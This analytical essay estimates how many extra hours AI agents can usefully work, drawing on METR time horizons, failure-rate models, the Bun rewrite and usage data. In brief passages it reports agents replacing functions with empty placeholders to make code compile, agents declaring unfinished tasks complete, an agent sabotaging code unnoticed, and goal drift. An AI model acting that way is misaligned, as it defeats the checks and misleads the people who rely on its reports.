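An agent could finish the accountant's 120-hour job in five days only if it ran for five days without ruining the work. Headlines about how long an AI can work rarely settle whether an agent can do this, because they mix up three lengths of time: how long the task would take a person, how long the agent runs, and how long it runs before it needs a person.

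Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete with how long it works in practice. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But when people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, only about one stretch of work in 1,000 lasted longer than 42 minutes. The five hours indicate how hard the tasks are, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

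### How METR measures task length

The best-known figures on task length come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In a long task, each step depends on what the worker learned from the earlier ones, so a thousand one-hour problems that different workers could do separately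 do not count as a 1,000-hour task.

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go instead of revising it. An agent that completes a task that takes a person 12 hours may therefore run for only a few hours.

Horizons grew quickly in the year to early 2026. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts were much too cautious.

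The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite contains few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and Cotra says the lengths of the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that time horizons grow at nearly the same rate under different assumptions about how long tasks take humans, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

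Newer models are probably too capable for the suite to measure well. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, substantially better than an earlier model at tasks with checkable results. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

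### The half-life model

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so an employer needs to know how success changes with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. He found that METR's early data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time. Success then falls the way a radioactive substance decays. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, then

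success rate = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 10 hours, an agent completes a one-hour task 93% of the time, a ten-hour task 50% of the time and a 40-hour task 6% of the time. It would complete the accountant's 120-hour job about once in 4,100 attempts. To complete that job 95% of the time, an agent would need a half-life of about 1,600 hours, which is most of the accountant's working year.

The model makes sense if a task is a chain of steps and failing any step can end the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 steps only 37% of the time. Requiring high reliability therefore makes the usable task length much shorter. In this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it, or nine minutes when the 50% horizon is 10 hours.

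Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a web version of Ord's argument, stresses that the half-life is measured in the time a human would need for the task, not in clock time, and that an agent with a constant failure rate has the same half-life at any point in the task. Such an agent still makes mistakes, but it does not tire the way people do. If it did, its failure rate would rise as the task went on.

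### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls as the task goes on. If so, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The usual way to allow for this is to add a second number, k, to the formula:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

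When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The failure rate falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online model of what agents cost, reports estimates by Hamilton that put k at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models and 0.37 for people. Larger models fail less often overall, but their k is no different from that of smaller models.

The table applies the formula to workers who all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

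| Length of task | k = 1 (half-life model) | k = 0.6 (low end for AI) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 120 hours | 0.02% | 5% | 18% |

So a person and an agent with the same 50% horizon can have very different success rates on long jobs. On the 120-hour job, the person would succeed nearly four times as often as the agent with a k of 0.6, and hundreds of times as often as an agent that followed the half-life model.

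A falling failure rate is some evidence against machine fatigue, but it does not rule it out. METR compares success across tasks of different lengths and does not record how often an agent goes wrong in the first hour of a run and in the tenth. A mixture of easy and impossible tasks would also make the failure rate seem to fall, because the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be ones that suit them. METR's results for GPT-5 look like such a mixture. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

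This also limits what an untiring agent can gain by retrying. If each attempt at a 40-hour task had an independent 6% chance of success, an agent would need about 16 attempts on average. At five times human speed, those would take about 128 hours, or just over five days, so endurance would make up for poor reliability. But retrying doesn't help an agent that fails the same task every time.

Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Difficulty rises steadily with length only beyond 30 minutes, which is another departure from the simple curves. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

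### Benchmark tasks and real work

Companies' records of their own agents suggest that AI models can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by benchmark scores. For the same models, the benchmark length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available in September 2026, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

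METR's tasks are much tidier than ordinary work because they are self-contained and a computer can score the answers. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. METR also bases its human times on people new to the project, who take longer than a regular employee would, and this lengthens the time horizons.

An 80% horizon can also mislead when the tasks vary a lot. If a quarter of a company's tasks are beyond its agents for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password, the agents never reach 80% at any length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. If agents failed at a constant rate and completed 80% of 12-minute tasks, they would complete less than 4% of three-hour tasks. The 12-minute horizon and the 46% figure may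 not cover the same models and tasks, but the gap is so large that the half-life model probably does not describe this work.

OpenAI describes its agents more favourably. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could complete some tasks of that length and still fail many shorter ones. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours is a long way from matching the accountant on a three-week job.

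### What goes wrong during a long run

Agents have no body clock and build up no sleep pressure, but their work can still get worse over a long run. A language model chooses each step by reading a record of the job so far, which includes its instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its tools. This record keeps growing, and any problems in it affect later steps.

One problem is that an agent's mistakes stay in its record of the task. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a long series of simple additions, along with the method and all the facts, so that any errors would come from execution. When they planted errors in a model's earlier answers, its later answers got worse. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

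A long record can make an agent perform worse even when everything in it is correct. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used facts at the start or end of a long input better than facts in the middle. An agent may therefore fail to act on an important instruction it read 20 hours ago, even if the instruction is still in its record.

Agents can also drift from their goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue a competing one. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but every model drifted to some degree.

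*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tested agents over much longer runs. They managed a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. No single decision was hard, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or went off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

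These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the growth in time horizons suggests that newer ones can keep working reliably for longer. The experiments still show why an agent's stamina may be below 1. The cause is a corrupted record rather than tiredness, so rest doesn't help, but a fresh copy of the model with a clean record can start work immediately.

### Fresh starts and written notes

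The main remedy is for the agent to write down what it has done and what remains, so that a new session can continue from the notes without the clutter of the old one. Like a handover between two doctors, this can fail if the notes leave something out. Agents therefore don't have perfect continuity, but their handovers are quick, because a new session can read a long file in minutes, whereas an accountant might need hours.

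If agents really do fail most often near the beginning of a job, each fresh start would return them to the riskiest stage. Restarting would not add this risk if the falling failure rate comes from a mixture of easy and impossible tasks. METR's data fit both explanations, so people who run long projects have to find out by trial and error how often to restart.

The best-documented example is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic. He used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

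Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then wrote a second document on how the program should manage its memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Every later agent worked from the same documents, so none had to keep the project's whole history in its own record.

For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. They saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, which kept the writer's mistakes from influencing them. In one case, the new code looked plausible and compiled without errors, but a reviewer noticed that it would free the same memory twice.

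Finally, the agents had an outside standard, a test suite with about a million checks. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Most office work has no comparable tests, so an agent preparing accounts overnight would have far fewer ways to discover that it had gone wrong.

The remedies didn't prevent every failure. About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a folder began undoing one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. Both times he changed the instructions and restarted the process. Nobody ran the project without the notes and reviewers for comparison, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

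### Eleven days on Bun

Sumner published an hourly log of the agents' commits, which are batches of saved changes. It covers 234 hours, from 7 a.m. on 4 May to 1 a.m. on 14 May. The agents made at least one commit in 207 of those hours (88%), and the longest gap was four hours. About a quarter of the commits came between midnight and 8 a.m.

A person on a 40-hour week would work about 56 hours in such a period. Counting every hour with a commit as a working hour gives an hours factor of 3.7, close to the maximum of 4.2. This count is generous because some hours contain only one commit. The factor also describes a whole system rather than a single agent, since at times 64 agents ran at once.

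Endurance explains only part of why the work was finished so quickly. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, 33 times as long as the 11 days it took. Working around the clock instead of average American hours accounts for a factor of 4.9. The remaining factor of almost 7 came from working faster and running parallel copies.

Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing the process when something went wrong. The nightly commits, presumably made while he slept, are decent evidence that the system could run for hours unattended. How long it would have lasted without him is unknown, and the false starts suggest that it could have spent a whole night producing useless code.

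### How long agents run before they stop

Bun was an exceptional project. In ordinary use of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's usage data. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops for any reason. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

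These figures are weak evidence of how long the agent could have run. Many turns are short because the request was small. The longest turns also lengthened smoothly between October and January, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the only cause. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent with more work. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%.

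The later decline may also be due more to changes in the users than in the software. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

The reasons for stopping matter more for endurance than the median does. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to offer the user a choice between approaches, 12% to request a password or other access, and 11% to get approval. Someone can answer such a question in a minute during the day, but an agent that asks at 6 p.m. may wait until 9 a.m., in which case it has worked no longer than a person would have.

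Anthropic's data end in early 2026 and cover only sessions in which a person was using Claude Code interactively. They leave out agents that companies set up to run unattended, which are most likely to work through the night.

### When people gained more from extra time

In November 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, such as making a training program run faster. METR gave human experts and AI agents the same problems and scored the quality of their solutions. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents.

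The experts made better use of the extra hours than the agents did, even though people tire and agents do not. The agents quickly found the easy improvements and then gained little, while the experts started more slowly but kept finding better ideas. An employer who compared them after two hours and extrapolated to a year would have greatly overestimated the agents.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script, a task much like one of the RE-Bench problems. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot study measured people and AI working together, so it doesn't show whether an agent alone would now keep making progress for 32 hours.

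The jump in time horizons suggests that agents now stay ahead of people for well over eight hours on problems of this kind. There is less reason to think so for work whose results are hard to check, because an agent can't use extra hours to improve its answer if it can't tell which answer is better.

### Outages and usage limits

An agent also stops when the service it runs on fails. Downtime of 1% adds up to 88 hours a year, and downtime of 0.1% to about nine. But even 1% downtime lowers the yearly hours factor only from 4.9 to 4.8.

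An outage can waste more time when nobody is around to restart the job. If a ten-minute outage stops a job at midnight and nobody restarts it until 9 a.m., the agent loses nine hours. One such failure a week would waste 5% of the agent's time, even though the service was down for only 0.1% of the week. Software that saves its progress and restarts automatically avoids most of this loss.

Failures often happen on the customer's side. The machine running the Bun agents ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and one slow search command could freeze it for minutes. METR has similar trouble with its own tests. Its roughly 1,000 runs for a new model should in theory take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and human checks of suspicious results usually stretch that to at least one to two weeks.

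Usage limits can reduce availability far more than outages do. If a subscription allowed 40 hours of agent time a week, the agent could work no more hours than a full-time employee, even if the service never went down. Customers can usually buy more time, so the limit is a matter of cost.

Governments can also cut off access to a model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the Fable model used for the rewrite later became unavailable because of American export controls. A firm that had replaced its night shift with that model would have needed another model, or people, to do the work during the shutdown.

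## How many extra hours do AI agents work in practice, and what limits them?

Most AI agents are idle for most of the day, even where people can use them freely. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours, although the company doesn't limit staff usage. One agent running all day would total 24 hours. Outside OpenAI, running times were much lower. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or 12% of the week.

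The heaviest users did far more, with OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile running about 71 agent-hours a day, 88% more than in early April. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which summarises the same research, reports that they regularly exceed 60 hours a day. Reaching 60 takes at least two and a half agents running around the clock, or seven and a half running for eight hours, and we can't tell from the totals which it was.

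### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, agents across its whole research organisation ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, whether or not the result is useful, so 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked.

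The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Because use varied so widely, the average of 24.8 hours is a poor guide to the typical researcher. If running time was spread as unevenly as spending, each person in the top tenth ran agents for at least 11.7 times as long as the median researcher. The average would then be at least 1.57 times the median, even if the bottom half ran no agents. The median researcher's agents would therefore have run for at most about 16 hours a day, and probably much less.

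The agents also needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose an agent works through a queue of such tasks overnight and stops at the first one that needs a person. If half of them do, it will finish one task on average before stopping. Since agents usually work several times faster than people, most of the night could go unused.

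Real agents may do better than this, because a researcher watching them may step in just to save time. They may also do worse, because OpenAI's figure leaves out failed tasks.

### Night shifts or parallel copies?

The investor Tomasz Tunguz interprets the threefold figure as factory shifts: one engineer supervises three shifts of machine time but is awake for only one. If he is right, nearly all of the ratio comes from endurance. But very different working patterns give the same total.

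| What each researcher's agents do | Agent-hours per human workday | Of which outside office hours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent runs for 124 of the week's 168 hours | 24.8 | at least 16.8 |
| Two agents run for eight hours by day, then one for 8.8 hours | 24.8 | 8.8 |
| Four agents run for 6.2 hours within the office day | 24.8 | 0 |

OpenAI does not report when its agents ran, so we can't tell how much of the 3.1 comes from agents working at night and how much from several working at once. Parallel work during the day could explain most of it. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who often run several programming agents at once, and eight of them typically ran three. Three agents that stay busy for an eight-hour day work a combined 24 hours.

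An agent can also start subagents, each of which takes on part of a job. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, but it doesn't say whether they count towards the 3.1. If they do, a single mid-afternoon request could add several agent-hours.

OpenAI's text doesn't fully support some of the figures Tunguz uses. He writes that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, but OpenAI gives four or more agents as an example of highly parallel work and states only that more researchers now work this way. Tunguz also assumes a "50% scrap rate" to estimate that half the night-shift hours yield finished work. But OpenAI's "over half" refers to successful tasks in which a person intervened, not to discarded work.

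His spending figures are also doubtful. He says the median rose 40-fold from $14 a day in late March, but OpenAI's chart appears to show about $50 by April, which would make the rise twelvefold. He also says the 40-fold increase bought three times the work-hours, but this compares growth in spending with the ratio of agent hours to human hours in August. OpenAI doesn't give that ratio for March, so we can't tell how many extra hours the money bought.

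### Use follows the working day

Use of Anthropic's Claude models closely follows the office week, according to hourly data the company published in June 2026. This suggests that agents don't commonly work night shifts, which would make use fairly steady around the clock. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Requests for help with business correspondence peak between 10 and 11 a.m., and requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Work tasks done with Claude at night or on weekends come more often from well-paid occupations such as marketing management and programming.

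These figures are shares of conversations, so they don't show how far total use falls at night. The hourly patterns also cover only ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and not Claude Code, which people are more likely to leave running alone. Conversation counts are also a poor measure of running time, because an agent that works on one request from 6 p.m. until 2 a.m. may count the same as a request for a recipe.

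Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million requests made over two weeks on a large commercial platform for AI agents. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. If day and night each lasted 12 hours, continuing at the daytime rate all night would have raised the weekday total by 70%.

Other services have similar cycles. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that requests were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), the daily and weekly pattern lasted all year, even as the mix of models and uses changed.

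Programming on public projects is an exception. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* counts pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that carry an AI agent's mark on the code-sharing site GitHub. From May to October 2026, the agents it tracks made only 2.3% fewer pull requests on an average weekend day than on a weekday. By comparison, the time-use survey implies that full-time American employees work about 78% fewer hours on a weekend day.

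The overall dip was small, but products differed widely. Pull requests from GitHub's own Copilot agent fell by 22% on weekends, while those from Claude Code, which made about two-thirds of the total, rose by 0.9%. Public projects include a lot of hobby programming, so high weekend activity may come from different people working on those days rather than from agents working while their owners rest.

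### Agents that run while people sleep

Companies now sell agents that start work without a person present. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) explains how Codex can run tasks on a schedule and leave the results for review. Claude Code has a similar feature, and Tessl's *Anthropic adds 'routines' to Claude Code for scheduled agent tasks* (2026) describes an agent that starts at 2 a.m. every night, reads a bug report, attempts a fix and drafts a pull request.

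There is much less evidence of how often people use them this way. Rhodes, in *OpenAI Codex usage data shows developers delegating complex tasks*, quotes a March 2026 OpenAI statement that developers give Codex long, hard tasks at the end of the day, but the quoted statement includes no numbers.

In *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, Gupta (2026) mentions hearing of enthusiasts who slept in short stretches so they could wake up and give their agents the next task. Of the pull requests that Gupta's code review company saw merged in April 2026, 27.6% showed signs that an agent had written all of the code. These changes were about as reliable as the ones people wrote. But the data don't include the time of day, and an agent can write a whole change while its user watches, so the 27.6% figure doesn't show how many extra hours agents work.

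The best data on unattended work come from the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied. Automatic triggers, rather than users, started 35.8% of its tasks, and these were spread fairly evenly over the day and night. Half of these automatic tasks lasted less than eight seconds, and 99% lasted about five minutes or less. Of the tasks that users started, 99% lasted about 25 minutes or less.

Many of the automatic tasks were repetitive. Among tasks that recurred, 88% belonged to groups that typically ran at least once every half hour, which looks more like routine checking than sustained overnight work. These data cover only one platform over two weeks, and other platforms may differ. OpenAI's June figures can't show whether they do, because Johnston and colleagues excluded agents that run from automated scripts.

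### The part that stays human

Human attention is one limit on how much work agents can usefully do. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with several processors, gives the size of the limit. If f is the share of a job that must stay human and s is how many times faster the rest gets done, then

gain = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Suppose the accountant has to do a tenth of her 120-hour job herself, including questioning the client and signing off the accounts. Even if an agent did the other 108 hours instantly, the job would still take her 12 hours. The agent therefore can't make the job more than ten times faster, however long it can run.

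The table applies the formula to agents that gain time in different ways. An agent that works at the accountant's speed but runs all week finishes its part 4.2 times faster, which matches the full-time hours factor.

| Share that stays human | Same speed, runs all week | Ten times as fast, office hours | Ten times as fast, runs all week | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 10 | 42 | no limit |
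| 10% | 3.2 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Long hours matter less once an agent is fast, if people still do part of the job. Running all week multiplies the fast agent's gain by 4.2 when people do none of the work, but by only about 1.6 when they do a tenth of it and about 1.2 when they do a quarter. The agent finishes its part so quickly that most of the time goes to waiting for people to finish theirs.

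The accountant could start other jobs while she waits, but each one would still need her for a tenth of the time it used to take. In a 40-hour week, she could handle at most 400 hours' worth of work, with agents doing 360 hours of it. That would take nine agents working office hours at her speed, or just over two running around the clock. If her attention is the limit, running agents at night means she needs fewer of them but doesn't increase total output.

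The human share may shrink as agents become more reliable, and some of the time people now spend on a job may be unnecessary. But OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

### Supervisors get tired

Supervising agents takes more effort than just watching them run. The people Long and colleagues interviewed often started a second or third agent while they waited for the first. One person with five or six running was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others didn't notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, so it sat idle during the working day.

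Human reading speed is a particular bottleneck. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write code five to seven times faster than people can read it. At six times, a person reading every line for eight hours could cover 80 minutes of one agent's writing. Agents also spend time running tests and reading files, so one reader could cover a run longer than 80 minutes, but not a whole night's output from several agents.

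Better tools can make it easier to keep track of agents. Long and colleagues had 16 developers do short programming tasks with and without a system for planning the agents' work and showing which ones needed attention. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with the system and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. They still had to judge the work themselves, and they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at correcting agents that had gone wrong.

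*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. But half of all respondents agreed with this and also rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. The most common complaint, from 59%, was about reviewing code they had not written. And 41% often found that an agent had declared a task complete when parts were missing or broken, so supervisors can't safely skip checking.

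In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI. According to Particle.news' *‘AI Brain Fry’ Emerges*, a summary of the study, 14% had experienced it. People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with less. Workers felt more productive with each tool they added up to the third, and less productive beyond that.

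These are self-reports, and people in demanding jobs may be both more tired and more likely to oversee AI. The survey also counted tools rather than agents. It is still reasonable evidence that supervision is tiring, and a tired supervisor may miss errors. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. Most missed it because they barely reviewed the code, so fatigue may not have been the cause, but adding more agents would leave even less time for review.

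If an accountant reviewing an AI agent's work becomes careless after six hours of checking, the firm can accept more errors, hire a second reviewer or leave some of the work unused.

### Computing power

The supply of computer chips also limits how many hours AI agents can work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with the chips it had when GPT-5 was its leading model. It began with an estimate that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, then worked out how many tokens would equal a person's day of work.

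Epoch used two methods to estimate the number of digital workers. The first is based on a person thinking at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and gives 80 million. The second is based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs to do a software task that takes a person an hour. It needs between 100,000 and a million, or 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

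Epoch's estimate of 7 million digital workers uses the eight-hour day only to define how much work counts as one worker. If each worked for 24 hours, it would need three times as many tokens a day, so the same chips would support about 2.3 million workers and produce the same amount. Multiplying the 7 million by three because AI doesn't sleep counts the same tokens three times.

The estimate also assumes that AI can do the work, and Epoch says GPT-5 could not have done 7 million people's jobs. OpenAI has added many chips since then, so the number is out of date, but when chips are the limit, an agent's extra hours still use computing time that could have gone to something else.

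Other work readily fills spare chips. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the chip time for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. An increase in the same type of training on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, average chip utilisation on weekdays fell from 74.8% during the day to 61.4% at night. Raising the night figure to the daytime level would increase chip use over the whole day by about 10%, again assuming 12 hours of each. That is far less than the 70% estimated from the number of requests. The chip figures cover the whole cluster, so other work may have used some of the capacity freed when requests fell at night. But a chip can also count as busy while handling few requests, in which case the spare capacity was more than 10%.

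### Cheaper tokens at quiet hours

Tunguz points out that companies usually pay for AI agents by the token, so an agent left idle overnight costs them nothing. Marshall's complaint about idle machinery still applies to the owner of the chips, who can respond by charging less at quiet times.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has twice introduced lower prices for off-peak use. Chen reports in *AI by night* that it offered discounts of up to 75% between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. in China, because daytime demand was straining its servers. In August 2026 it began charging half as much for off-peak tokens as for peak ones. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* quotes the company's reason, "to allocate resources more reasonably", and gives a peak price of $3.96 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model.

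DeepSeek's peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, according to APIYI's *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026). An agent that used tokens at a steady rate all day and night would pay half price for 17 of its 24 hours, so on average it would pay 35% less per token than an agent running only at peak times. By contrast, the median respondent in the Belgian experiment wanted 36% more pay to work nights.

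Some customers don't get the discount because, for example, the reseller APIYI charges them the peak rate for DeepSeek's models at all hours. DeepSeek also raised its prices when it introduced the discount, so the new off-peak rate for V4-Pro is still more than double the old rate of 87 cents.

DeepSeek charges less when demand in China is low. In New York in summer, its peak hours run from 9 p.m. to midnight and from 2 to 6 a.m. An American firm would pay half price to run an agent during the office day and full price for much of the night.

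## How large is the endurance share when the numbers are combined?

The endurance share depends mostly on whether the work would stop at night without an agent. If it would, an untiring worker produces about 5.2 times as much in a year as a person of the same skill and speed. If colleagues already cover the night, the untiring worker adds no output and saves the firm only the roughly 11% extra that a relay of people costs.

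Only some of the numbers behind these estimates are measurements.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in a year ÷ hours an average American works | 4.9 | Measured |
| Person's stamina | 0.93 | Measured in a call centre, assumed for other jobs |
| Agent's stamina | 1 | Assumed |
| Extra cost of covering the week in shifts | 11% | Calculated from an assumed 10% premium and 15-minute handovers |
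| Hours an agent runs before it needs a person | 2, 16 or 64 | Assumed |
| Agent's speed compared with a person's | 8.8 | Measured on 16 tasks in 2025 |
| Agent's share of work accepted, compared with a person's | 0.5 | Assumed |

### With matched capability

Take a tax specialist whose work nobody else at the firm can do. An equally capable agent has 4.9 times her hours. It also gains a factor of about 1.07 from stamina, which is 1 divided by 0.93, the low end of the range for ordinary schedules. Multiplying the two factors gives a ceiling of 5.2, all from endurance.

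For a job that people already cover in shifts, the factor is 1.11. This factor compares costs rather than output, so multiplying it by 4.9 would count the night hours twice.

Most agents today fit neither description, because they run for a while and then need a person. Suppose an agent can run for u hours before it needs someone who works from nine to five, Monday to Friday. During office hours that person answers at once, so the agent runs for all 40. The person also sets it going again before leaving. Each of the four nights between working days lasts 16 hours, and the weekend lasts 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. The agent runs for u hours of each gap, or for the whole gap if u is longer:

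weekly hours = 40 + 4 × min(u, 16) + min(u, 64)

Here min means the smaller of the two numbers. Dividing the result by 40 gives the hours factor.

| Hours before the agent needs a person | Hours run per week | Hours factor | Hours factor if stops come at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 80 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 120 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 168 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The last column assumes that the agent is equally likely to stop in any hour and runs for u hours on average. Some runs then end early in the night, and the long ones can't make up for them because their extra hours come in the morning, when the person is back.

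Each additional hour of unattended running adds five hours a week, up to a limit of 16 hours. Beyond that, each additional hour adds only one, because only the weekend break is longer than 16 hours. Going from two hours to 16 therefore adds more time than going from 16 to 64.

Realistic values of u are hard to find. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research projects in which agents worked for between 6.5 and 11.7 hours before finishing a first draft, without asking permission or getting research advice. Those times give an hours factor of 1.8 to 2.5. The agents stopped because the draft was done, so they might have been able to run longer. But a second agent had to restart them 14 times, mostly after they hit usage limits. Without it, they would have had to wait for a person each time. One project spent 6.3 hours waiting for its limits to reset, which would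 take up 39% of a 16-hour night.

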